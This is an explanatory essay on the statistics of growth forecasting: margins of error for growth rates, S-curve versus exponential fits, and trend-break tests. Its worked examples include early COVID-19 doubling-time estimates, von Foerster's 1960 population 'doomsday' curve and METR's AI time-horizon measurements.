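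More frequent readings don't narrow the margin of error if they only divide the same events into smaller counts. Splitting weekly totals into daily ones gives seven times as many points, but each count is smaller and, with Poisson noise, about √7 times as noisy on a log scale, so the two effects cancel. The margin of error then depends on the number of events and how widely their dates are spread.

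The formula holds only if the true path is a straight line on the log scale, the scatter is equal along that line, and the errors are independent. If the path is curved, s mixes random error with the misfit of the line. Independence is the assumption that most often fails in practice. If each error carries over half of the previous one, the true standard error in a long series is about 1.7 times what the formula gives.

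### The eight weeks in full

For the clinic's series, the fitted line and what it leaves over are as follows.

| Week | New cases | Fitted line | Residual (log scale) | Change in log since last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.08 | |
| 2 | 5 | 3.4 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.1 | −0.72 | −0.92 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 0.19 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.1 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 5 | 7.4 | −0.39 | −0.34 |
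| 7 | 11 | 9.0 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 12 | 11.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The slope, r, is 0.197 per week. The squared residuals add up to 0.933, so s is √(0.933/6), or 0.394, and the standard error is 0.394·√(12/504), or 0.061. Multiplying by 2.45 gives a margin of 0.149 and a 95% interval of 0.048 to 0.346. The best estimate of the doubling time is 3.5 weeks, with an interval of 2 to 14 weeks. This interval is lopsided because the doubling time is proportional to 1/r, which rises steeply as r approaches zero, so it is better to calculate the interval for r first and then convert its ends.

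Two weeks earlier, the clinic could not have told that the disease was spreading, because its first six counts give an r of 0.13 with an interval of −0.16 to 0.43, which includes zero.

Karami and colleagues propose measuring this uncertainty by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end, so a value of 1 means a tenfold ratio. The upper end of the clinic's interval is 7.2 times the lower end, which gives a value of 0.86. In most of their simulations this value fell as data were added, but they warn that a narrow interval may still miss the true value more often than it should.

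Poisson regression gives almost the same slope, 0.201, with a slightly larger standard error of 0.065. But its interval is narrower, at 0.07 to 0.33, because the Poisson model assumes the size of the noise instead of estimating it from the data, and so can use the multiplier of 1.96. The counts scatter around the Poisson curve with a variance of only 0.55 times the mean, so they show no sign of extra variation. However, extra variation could easily go undetected with only eight points, so the wider interval is more prudent to report.

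Both intervals become very wide in a forecast. Twelve weeks after the last count, the log-linear trend reaches 116 cases a week, with an interval of 11 to 1,200, even if the growth rate stays the same.

### If the shocks are permanent

All these intervals assume that a bad week leaves no trace. The count falls below the line, and the next one starts from the line again. In a random walk with drift, shocks are permanent and each value starts from the last:

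yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + r + uₜ,

where uₜ is a random shock with standard deviation σ per week. The natural estimate of r is the average weekly change. The intermediate values cancel in that average, leaving (y_last − y_first)/T, where T is the number of weeks between the first and last readings. Its standard error is σ/√T.

This formula contains no term for the number of readings. Daily data would split each weekly shock into seven smaller ones with the same total variance, so they would improve the estimate of σ but not of r. Only a longer span reduces the error in r, and halving that error takes a span four times as long, compared with about 1.6 times as long for independent errors around a trend.

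Treating the clinic's counts as a random walk gives nearly the same growth rate, 0.198. But the weekly changes have a standard deviation of 0.68, so the standard error is 0.68/√7, or 0.26. The 95% interval is therefore −0.43 to 0.83, which includes a rapid decline. If the changes kept the same average and standard deviation, the clinic would need about 48 weeks of them for the interval to exclude zero.

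Whether the clinic has detected growth therefore depends on the choice of model, and the weekly changes in the table provide some evidence for choosing. The count dropped to 2 in week 3 and returned to 6, close to the line, in week 4. It dropped again in week 6 and recovered in week 7. Independent errors around a trend produce this pattern, because an unusually low count lowers the change before it and raises the change after it. In a long series, the correlation between successive changes would be −0.5. In a random walk, successive changes are uncorrelated, though in samples of only seven changes the measured correlation averages −0.14, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The clinic's value is −0.62, which favors the trend but doesn't rule out the random walk.

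The size of the scatter also gives little reason to add permanent shocks to the model. For counts averaging around six, Poisson noise alone should produce a standard deviation of about 0.4 on a log scale, and the residuals have one of 0.39. Counting noise is temporary, since the error in one count doesn't carry over to the next.

An outbreak always has some permanent shocks, because the luck of its first few infections affects all later numbers. *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* simulates 400 epidemics with the same underlying growth rate and fits two S-shaped curves to each. The confidence intervals, which ignored this early luck, contained the true rate in only 43% of cases with the logistic curve and 65% with the more flexible Richards curve. For the clinic, the trend interval is probably somewhat too narrow and the random-walk interval far too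 wide. Permanent shocks accumulate over years rather than weeks, so the random walk deserves more weight for a long economic or technological series.

### How fast did COVID-19 double in early 2020?

Early estimates of COVID-19's doubling time in Wuhan ranged from about two days to more than seven. Li and colleagues estimated 7.4 days, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 14, and a growth rate r of 0.10 per day. An r of exactly 0.10 implies a doubling time of 6.9 days, but they probably summarized the two quantities separately, and the average of the possible doubling times is longer than the doubling time at the average rate. They used patients in Wuhan who fell ill between December 10 and January 4 and had no link to the seafood market that many early patients had visited. They chose the January 4 cutoff because they expected doctors to find a larger share of cases after the city announced the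 outbreak on December 31. This precaution was sound but left them with little data. Only 47 of the 425 patients had fallen ill before January 1, and 26 of those had links to the market.

*Nowcasting and forecasting the potential domestic and international spread of the 2019-nCoV* (Wu, Leung and Leung, 2020) estimated the epidemic's growth from infected travelers found outside mainland China rather than from Wuhan's own case counts. Only about 3,600 people a day normally flew abroad from Wuhan, so a few exported cases implied a large epidemic in the city. The model used a Poisson distribution for the exported cases and assumed that animals had infected 86 people in December. It gave a doubling time of 6.4 days, with an interval of 5.8 to 7.1 days.

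Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, applied the same idea to travel within China, where the numbers were much larger. They estimated from mobile phone data that 40,000 to 140,000 people a day left Wuhan for other provinces before the city closed on January 23. One of their models used the dates on which the first infected traveler reached each of 26 provinces, and gave an r of 0.29 per day. Another used the daily counts of new cases outside Hubei, Wuhan's province, from January 19 to 26, and gave 0.30. If other provinces were finding a growing share of cases, the estimate could be as low as 0.21. Overall, they estimated an r of 0.21 to 0.30 per day, or a doubling time of 2.3 to 3.3 days.

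The kind of data does not by itself explain the gap. In the *Quantitative compendium*, estimates from reported cases range from 2.5 to 7.4 days, and those from exported cases range from about 2.3 to 7.3 days. *Evidence for pre‐symptomatic transmission of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID‐19) in China*, which used cases outside Hubei and corrected for late reports, gives an estimate within both ranges, 5.3 days.

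Zhao, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *BETS*, trace much of the difference to the closure of Wuhan. To become an exported case, a resident had to catch the virus and then leave before the closure. Someone infected 20 days before it had 20 days in which to travel, while someone infected the day before had one. If L is the date of the closure, the number of exported residents infected on day t is therefore proportional to e^(rt)·(L − t), which grows at a rate of

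r − 1/(L − t).

If the true r were 0.30, exported cases would appear to grow at 0.20 ten days before the closure and at 0.10 five days before. The distortion is somewhat milder for dates of first symptoms, which Wu and colleagues used. Zhao and colleagues think the 6.4-day estimate most likely resulted from not allowing for this distortion. They corrected for it using data on 378 travelers from Wuhan, found in 14 places in East and Southeast Asia that had published details of every case. They estimated a doubling time of 2.3 days, with an interval of 2.1 to 2.5.

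They also suggest that limited testing led Li and colleagues to underestimate the growth rate. Missed cases would cause that only if the share of cases missed was rising. The small number of cases seems at least as good an explanation, given how wide the interval was.

Changes in how cases are counted can also make the fast estimates too fast. China issued seven versions of its COVID-19 case definition between January 15 and March 3, 2020. The first required a link to Wuhan, four clinical signs of pneumonia and a full genome sequence of the virus. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, estimate that the second version raised the share of infections counted as cases by a factor of 7.1, and that two later revisions raised it by factors of 2.8 and 4.2. Wuhan's cases before January 23 doubled every 4.5 days in the unadjusted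 counts, but every 8.7 days after adjustment for these changes.

The disagreement looks moderate in days but is enormous after a month of unchecked growth:

| Estimate | Cases used | Doubling time in days | Growth over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsang and colleagues, adjusted | Wuhan, by onset | 8.7 (7.3–10.8) | 11-fold |
| Li and colleagues | Wuhan, by onset, to January 4 | 7.4 (4.2–14) | 17-fold |
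| Wu and colleagues | Travelers found outside mainland China | 6.4 (5.8–7.1) | 26-fold |
| *Evidence for pre‐symptomatic transmission* | Outside Hubei, mostly travelers from Wuhan | 5.3 (4.3–6.7) | 51-fold |
| Tsang and colleagues, unadjusted | Wuhan, by onset | 4.5 (4.1–4.8) | 100-fold |
| Sanche and colleagues | Travelers to other provinces | 2.3–3.3 (range of estimates) | 550- to 8,400-fold |
| Zhao and colleagues | Travelers found in 14 places | 2.3 (2.1–2.5) | 8,400-fold |

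Tsang and colleagues name Sanche and colleagues' estimate among those that changing case definitions might have inflated. But the daily counts in the second model run from January 19 to 26, and the definition of a case did not change between January 18 and January 27, which weakens the objection. (The January 22 version changed only the severity categories.) Faster reporting is a more serious worry. As delays shorten, people who fell ill on different days are reported together, so growth by date of report looks steeper. Sanche and colleagues found that the time from first symptoms to hospital fell from 5.5 days to 1.5 around January 18, though their model did include estimated delays.

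To get the adjusted figure of 8.7 days, Tsang and colleagues estimated the growth rate and the effect of each new definition from the same case curves. As with the clinic's jump after week 4, such a fit can attribute real growth to better counting. They reduced this risk by assuming that each new definition had the same effect in three regions.

Deaths provide a partly separate check, because doctors are less likely to overlook a fatal case than a mild one. Reported deaths in Hubei in late January grew at 0.22 to 0.27 per day, which Sanche and colleagues consider incompatible with a rate of 0.1. Zhao and colleagues report that in Italy, Spain and the United States, cases and deaths both grew more than 100-fold in the 20 days after the first 100 cases and 10 deaths, a doubling time of about three days. Testing was expanding in those countries too, in the United States from fewer than 300 people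 a day to more than 10,000 within weeks, but it is harder to explain the growth in deaths that way than the growth in cases. The most plausible doubling time for Wuhan therefore seems to be around three days or slightly less.

If so, the true value lay outside both Li and colleagues' interval and Wu and colleagues' interval. The second was quite narrow, but a confidence interval covers only the noise that its model includes, and this one didn't allow for mistaken assumptions about who could travel. Wu and colleagues did test their assumption about how many people animals had infected, and doubling that number lowered their estimate of the reproduction number from 2.68 to 2.42. Comparing estimates whose likely biases differ gives a better idea of the real uncertainty than any single interval.

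The slower figures were still in use when the pandemic reached Europe. At the British government's briefing on March 16, officials warned that cases could double "every five or six days", as Zhao and colleagues recount. Less than two weeks later, the officials revised this to three to four days. Over 30 days, cases would grow 44-fold at the midpoint of the first range and 380-fold at the midpoint of the second.

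## Telling an exponential from an S-curve or a faster curve

A forecaster can measure the growth rate well and still not know how long the growth will last. The data used to estimate r come from early on, when whatever will eventually slow the growth has hardly had any effect. Fitting an S-curve to these data will still produce a ceiling and a date for the slowdown, and fitting a faster curve will produce a date on which the quantity becomes infinite. Either result may depend more on the chosen formula than on the data.

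### What early data reveal about the ceiling

Sandberg and colleagues write any S-curve as

y′ = k·H(y)·y,

where y′ is the increase per unit of time, k is the initial growth rate, and H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling L. The growth rate at any moment is k·H(y). For the logistic curve, H(y) = 1 − y/L. The next table compares that curve with an exponential that has the same start and the same k.

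| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate, as a share of k | Gap between exponential and logistic | Initial doubling times left before the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 90% | 11% | 3.2 |
| 20% | 80% | 25% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 |

About four doubling times before the inflection point, the growth rate has fallen by only a twentieth. The clinic with eight weekly counts could not have detected that fall, because the standard error of its estimated growth rate was almost a third of the estimate. The gap in the third column is also harder to see in practice than the table suggests, because an analyst who fits an exponential will get a slightly lower r, which removes most of the gap.

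The logistic curve is a favorable case because its damping begins at once. Sandberg and colleagues also consider H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), under which growth is purely exponential up to half the ceiling and slows only after that. They plot four such curves, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. All four coincide exactly up to 0.25, and the three with the highest ceilings coincide up to 0.5. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from the shared part could not distinguish the curves, so the ceiling is statistically unidentifiable from early data. The slowdown also comes with little warning. The inflection point on these curves occurs when damping begins, and growth reaches 90% of the ceiling 1.6 of the original doubling times later.

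Damping can quite plausibly start late in real processes. The first buyers of a new technology are often enthusiasts, so their purchases are weak evidence of how many other people will ever want it. Sandberg and colleagues simulate a similar effect in a disease spreading through a population where 10% of people differ from the rest in immunity and incubation period. Two quite different sets of values for these traits produced the same case curve for 18 days, and then the curves diverged strongly.

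If an analyst somehow knows that the curve is logistic, the ceiling becomes identifiable in principle, because three exact values determine all three parameters. But the smallest error can ruin the result. Suppose that an outbreak follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 cases, and that its running total is 10.0, 19.8 and 38.8 in weeks 0, 1 and 2. The clinic records 10 and 20 for the first two. What it then concludes depends on the third count:

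| Total in week 2 | Fitted ceiling | Forecast for week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 200 | 198 |
| 39 | 400 | 389 |
| 40 | none, growth is exponential | 10,240 |
| 41 | none, growth is faster than exponential | infinite after 5.6 weeks |

The true total in week 10 is 912. Even the correctly rounded count of 39 gives a ceiling less than half the true one. With two more cases, the formula returns a ceiling of −400, so the damping term becomes 1 + y/400 and speeds growth up, and the S-curve turns into a hyperbola-like curve that soon reaches infinity. This sensitivity to small changes in the count is called weak identifiability. More data would help here, whereas only later data would help with the curves that coincide exactly.

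Karami and colleagues measured how much later the data must be. They simulated epidemics with a final size of 20,000 cases and fitted a generalized logistic curve to the first 20 days, the first 30, and so on up to 90 days, repeating each case 500 times. They judged the fits with their practical identifiability index, the logarithmic measure applied earlier to the clinic's interval. A parameter is tightly constrained if its index is below 0.1, where the upper end of its interval is at most 1.26 times the lower, and poorly constrained if its index is 1 or more. The final size was the least well constrained of the curve's parameters, and data from before the peak in new cases did little to constrain it. When the simulated counts varied more than a Poisson distribution allows, the interval for the final size could widen as growth began to slow. It narrowed sharply only once the data extended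 past the peak.

These results are optimistic because Karami and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve that generated their data. A forecaster in a real epidemic may also fit the wrong kind of curve.

### Inflection points that follow the forecaster

Fitted S-curves tend to place the inflection point close to the present, which does more harm than errors that fall equally in both directions. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a contagion person by person and fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative cases at successive dates. Until the real inflection point, at about time 20, each later forecast put the inflection point later.

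Their explanation is that early data contain no scale for the ceiling other than the current level, so estimates drift toward twice that level, which puts the inflection point at the present. They suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, provided that damping strengthens at least in proportion to the level. If damping is strong early and then weakens, the estimate is more likely to be an upper bound. A forecaster can check for the problem by dropping the latest few readings and refitting the curve. If the estimated inflection point moves back by about the length of the period dropped, its date carries little information.

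Several forecasts have erred in this way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and other forecasters have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production kept rising. A July 2020 study predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people in total. By September 2021, when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the number of cases was at least ten times as high. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives two more examples. Each year, official solar power forecasts showed installations levelling off, and United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates repeatedly showed the fall slowing.

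Both collections contain only failures that somebody selected, so we can't use them to estimate how often S-curve forecasts fail. But the errors are in the direction the simulation predicts. Oil is the most instructive case because forecasters had decades of good data and a sound argument for a ceiling, since the world contains a finite amount of oil. It shows that knowing a ceiling exists helps little without knowing roughly where it is.

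A close fit to past data does not show that a forecaster has chosen the right curve. In 1998, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam reported simulating series from known processes and trying to identify the process from the data. They concluded, in a passage quoted by Sandberg and colleagues, that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification". The table of three counts is an extreme example, since every row fits its data perfectly.

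### An S-curve fitted to AI time horizons

A 2026 dispute over METR's time horizons, which rate AI models by how long humans take to do the tasks the models can complete, tested these warnings unusually quickly. METR describes the horizons' growth as exponential. Ge and colleagues, who had the idea of multiplying S-curves discussed earlier, also fitted a single logistic curve to the same data, using the 15 models that METR had labeled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, five and a half months before the last model.

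They don't state a ceiling in the text, but the date of the inflection point implies one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists original estimates of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so a curve that inflects in June, about midway between these estimates, must have a ceiling of a little over 200 minutes, or about three and a half hours.

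Ge and colleagues fitted this curve to horizons in minutes, whereas METR fits a straight line to their logarithms. A logistic curve with that ceiling and midpoint puts GPT-4's horizon at roughly 15 seconds, but METR had measured 5.4 minutes. On a log scale this is a large error, a factor of about 20. In minutes the error is only about 5, the same as missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 3%. A fit to minutes is therefore barely affected by the models of 2019 to 2023 and depends mostly on those of 2025.

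METR's confidence intervals suggest that the errors in its measurements are roughly proportional to the measured values rather than constant in minutes, so it is better to fit their logarithms than the minutes themselves. The interval for GPT-4 runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes and the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 81 to 411 minutes, so both extend about a factor of two either side of the estimate.

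The scale also affects how well each curve seems to fit. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 squared minutes for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, more than twelve times as much. But METR's curve wasn't meant to minimize errors in minutes. An exponential fitted to minutes has less than three times the logistic curve's error, and the logistic curve has an extra parameter that helps it fit. Ge and colleagues themselves call the comparison unfair, for the same reason.

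The remaining evidence for a slowdown comes from very few models. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, the frontier grew at a rate of 2.0 per year. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it grew at 0.8 per year. A logistic curve would show a drop like this just after its inflection point, but the observed drop depends on a single pair of measurements, each uncertain by a factor of two.

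Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to provide a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible, acknowledged that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and said that data alone could not rule out either view. In their conclusion, however, they describe the growth as "not exponential" but plateauing or possibly linear. Their evidence doesn't establish that, though their more cautious reading of it seems right to me.

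METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for rejecting logistic fits. The first is that METR has seen no evidence of growth slowing down. The second is that the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". For example, according to Ge and colleagues, METR's own logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future, while theirs put it in the past. The second reason is stronger, but it also means that the data can't rule out a ceiling.

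New models soon rose above the curve. METR had published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, almost seven weeks before Ge and colleagues posted their paper, but their 15 models do not include it. Including it would have removed the apparent slowdown after GPT-5. That estimate alone could not refute the curve, because its uncertainty interval started at 110 minutes. In February 2026 METR added GPT-5.2, at about 6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours.

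The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have changed an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. According to METR (2026), leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, and correcting for errors in the human working times might lower it by up to 60%, which would leave at least 4.8 hours. METR had also changed its set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the fitted ceiling by the same percentage would put it at about 5.4 hours. Any one of these corrections leaves Opus 4.6 above the original ceiling, though several together might not.

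Later measurements leave much less doubt. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Forty hours is more than eleven times the ceiling of the logistic curve.

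Ge and colleagues' other model, the product of two S-curves, allowed for more growth. Its inflection point for reasoning was 6 June 2026, and it stayed close to METR's exponential until early July, then leveled off. Extending METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would give a horizon of 9.5 hours for November 2026. The measured horizons are about four times as long, so this model also seems to have predicted a plateau too early.

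This evidence rules out a particular ceiling on a particular kind of task, but it doesn't show that time horizons will keep growing exponentially. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on work requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Growth on such tasks could follow a different curve.

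The shape of the curve also depends on how ability is measured. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, comparing their estimates of how difficult the tasks were for AI with how long people took. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons grew exponentially. But because equal ratios of human time can represent different increases in difficulty, that growth doesn't show whether the underlying ability follows an exponential, an S-curve or something faster.

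### The day world population was due to become infinite

The opposite mistake is to read a finite-time singularity into the data. Its best-known example is a paper that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Science* in 1960, under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They fitted estimates of world population over almost two thousand years with the curve

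N = 179 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is in billions and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero in November 2026, at which point the population becomes infinite. They gave the date a margin of 5.5 years.

Since the exponent is close to 1, the population on this curve doubles each time the remaining time halves. The growth rate is 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which was about 1.5% a year in 1960 and keeps rising as t approaches 2026.87. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that the rate rises because people cooperate, and a larger population that can communicate is better at overcoming the natural hazards that limit its growth.

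The table compares the curve with United Nations estimates of what happened. Each growth rate is the average over the ten years that follow.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate on the curve | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
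| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | | |

The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, within a few years of the paper, and then fell as families had fewer children. On 13 November 2026 the world's population was about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1% a year.

Anyone who compared only the levels would have noticed the divergence very late. The actual population stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s, so for more than thirty years the world seemed ahead of schedule for the singularity. The growth rates diverged much sooner. In the 1980s the curve implied growth of 2.4% a year, but the population grew by 1.8%. A change in growth rate takes a long time to show up in the level, which is a good reason to plot growth rates as well as the series itself.

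A forecaster in 1960 could also have checked whether the birth rates the curve required were possible. Few national populations have grown by more than about 4% a year without immigration, because there is a limit to how many children women can have and how fast. The curve passes 4% in 2002, so its last 24 years were never possible. This was enough to reject the predicted date, though not to tell when growth would slow. The curve fit the past well, and growth rates had risen for centuries. The mistake was to assume that whatever had raised them would continue to do so at rates nobody had yet observed.

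### What can help to settle the shape

A ceiling known from outside the data makes the largest difference. If a quantity y follows a logistic curve with initial growth rate k and ceiling L, the time left before its inflection point is

ln((L − y)/y)/k.

The outbreak from the first section had almost 11,000 cases and a growth rate of 0.1 per day. Its inflection point is 45 days away if the ceiling is one million cases and 38 days away if the ceiling is 500,000. Halving the ceiling brings the date forward by only one doubling time, so a rough idea of the ceiling is enough for a useful date. The exact form of the damping matters about as little in this example, since the inflection point would also be 38 days away if growth stayed purely exponential up to half of the higher ceiling.

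For a disease, the ceiling can't exceed the population. Sandberg and colleagues mention a tighter estimate for a population that mixes evenly, where new infections start to decline once a share 1 − 1/R of people are immune, R being the reproduction number. That share is 33% to 67% for R between 1.5 and 3. An uncontrolled epidemic overshoots this level and eventually infects 58% to 94% of people, a range less than a factor of two wide. The calculation fails if people change their behavior, as they did in 2020, because growth then slows long before the disease runs out of people to infect.

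An analyst should also check whether a ceiling comes from the process or from the way it is measured. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge for AI models, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4, but only to 90.2% for GPT-4.1. Lee explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. The scores do follow an S-curve, but that is weak evidence of whether the models stopped improving. Time horizons have no fixed maximum, although METR's estimates above 16 hours were unreliable until it added longer tasks.

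Measuring the mechanism of growth can also reveal damping before it appears in the total. Karami and colleagues found that analysts who knew only the number of new cases could hardly separate how fast people transmit a disease from how fast they recover. Adding counts of infectious and recovered people made the estimates much more precise. For a technology, the equivalent is to track its inputs and physical limits. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, where an engineer could have calculated the limit of each type of engine. It adds that AI forecasters can do this for some inputs, such as data centers, but not for others, such as new ideas about training.

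Knowing the growth rate may not help much in estimating where an S-curve will level off. Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy values from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. However, they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The midpoint of that range is 1, so estimates near 1 were likely even with useless data. The estimates also varied slightly more when the growth rate was known, with a standard deviation of 0.19 instead of 0.14.

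When outside knowledge is lacking, the best test of rival curves is how well they predict data they weren't fitted to. METR ran this test on curves that relate an AI model's success rate to the length of a task. It set aside one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each type of curve to the rest, and predicted the results for the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model gave the best predictions, better than those of more flexible curves that could fit the existing data more closely.

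For growth over time, the latest data should be set aside for the test, because almost any smooth curve can easily fill random gaps in the middle of a series. The test works only where the curves' predictions differ by more than the noise. The predictions of a logistic curve with a ceiling of three and a half hours and an exponential that doubles every seven months differed clearly within a year. Von Foerster's curve and an exponential growing at 2% a year from 1960 would both have come within 7% of the world's population in 1990, but the growth rate distinguished them.

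## Testing whether AI progress has sped up

In January 2026, METR published two doubling times for AI time horizons. A line fitted to models released since 2019 gives 196 days, and a line starting in 2024 gives 89 days. Over three years, time horizons would grow about 48-fold at the first rate and about 5,000-fold at the second, so any forecast depends heavily on whether growth really sped up. Statisticians call a date at which the slope or level of a trend changes a trend break, and they have standard tests for one.

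### One line or two

The basic test fits a straight line to the series, using logarithms if the series grows exponentially, and then fits a line that may bend at a date τ. The bent line always fits at least as well, so what matters is how much better it fits. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared residuals for the straight and bent lines, and n is the number of points, the test statistic is

F = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₂/(n − 3)).

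The bent line has 3 fitted parameters (its starting level, slope and change of slope), so 12 data points would leave 9 degrees of freedom. If the bend reduced the sum of squares from 1.8 to 1.0, F would be (1.8 − 1.0)/(1.0/9) = 7.2. If the analyst had fixed the date of the bend before seeing the data, noise alone would give an F above 5.1 only 5% of the time, so 7.2 would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.025.

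People usually notice a bend first and then test for it at the date where it looks strongest. This gives noise many chances to produce a large F, but the ordinary p-value is calculated as if there were only one. In 1993 the economist Donald Andrews worked out how much higher the threshold should be. For a single shift in the level of a long series, at an unknown date in the middle 70% of the data, the 5% threshold is about 8.7 instead of 3.8. In an ordinary test, an F of 8.7 would have a p-value of 0.003.

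The right threshold depends on the kind of break and the length of the series, so simulation is the safest way to find it. An analyst can generate a thousand straight lines with the same number of points and the same scatter as the real data, search each for its best bend, and count how many give an F at least as large as the real one. Another method is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty of ln n for every parameter, including the date of the break. In the example, the bend improves the fit by 7.1 and adds 5.0 to the penalty, so the model with the bend has a slightly better BIC. Different tests often give different results for borderline breaks like this one.

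Choosing where a trend line starts also gives an analyst several chances to find a speed-up. Someone who fits lines starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024 and reports the steepest has had three chances, and the line starting in 2024 is fitted to the fewest points.

### A jump or a lasting change of slope

A new technique can raise performance once and leave the pace of progress as it was. To allow for this, the analyst fits

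y = a + b·t + d·J + c·J·(t − τ),

where J is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The jump is d and the change of slope is c. In a long forecast c matters much more, because its effect grows every year while that of d stays the same.

A one-off jump looks like faster growth if the fitted model has no term for it. When a jump of size d falls in the middle of a window of length T, the slope of a single line fitted to the window rises by 1.5·d/T. A jump worth eight months of ordinary progress therefore makes progress over a two-year window look 50% faster. Starting the window after the jump removes the error, but the analyst must then wait for enough data points to estimate the slope.

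A doubling of the growth rate in METR's time horizons would take about a year to detect. The 95% intervals for recent models extend about a factor of two either side of the estimate, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.36 on a log scale. If a new leading model appears every two months and the growth rate doubles from 1.29 per year (a doubling time of 196 days), the change in slope is 2.5 standard errors after six models. That is enough for an analyst who knew the date of the change in advance. After seven models it is 3.2 standard errors, which also exceeds the higher threshold for an unknown date. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the same point about short windows. METR's intervals for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially, although the later model was clearly more capable.

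Prediction is again the most convincing test, because a chance pattern in old data usually won't describe data that arrive later.

### How fast do METR's time horizons double?

METR's January 2026 update increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Its doubling times, in days, depend on both the starting year and the set of tasks:

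| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the 196-day figure for the new tasks combines those models' old estimates with new estimates for later models.

Most of the apparent speed-up since 2023 shows up only with the new tasks. Growth since 2023 was 50% faster than growth since 2019 on the new tasks but only 18% faster on the old ones, where the intervals around the two estimates overlap widely. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The speed-up since 2024 depends less on which tasks are used, because growth was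 1.8 times as fast as the full trend on the old tasks and 2.2 times as fast on the new ones.

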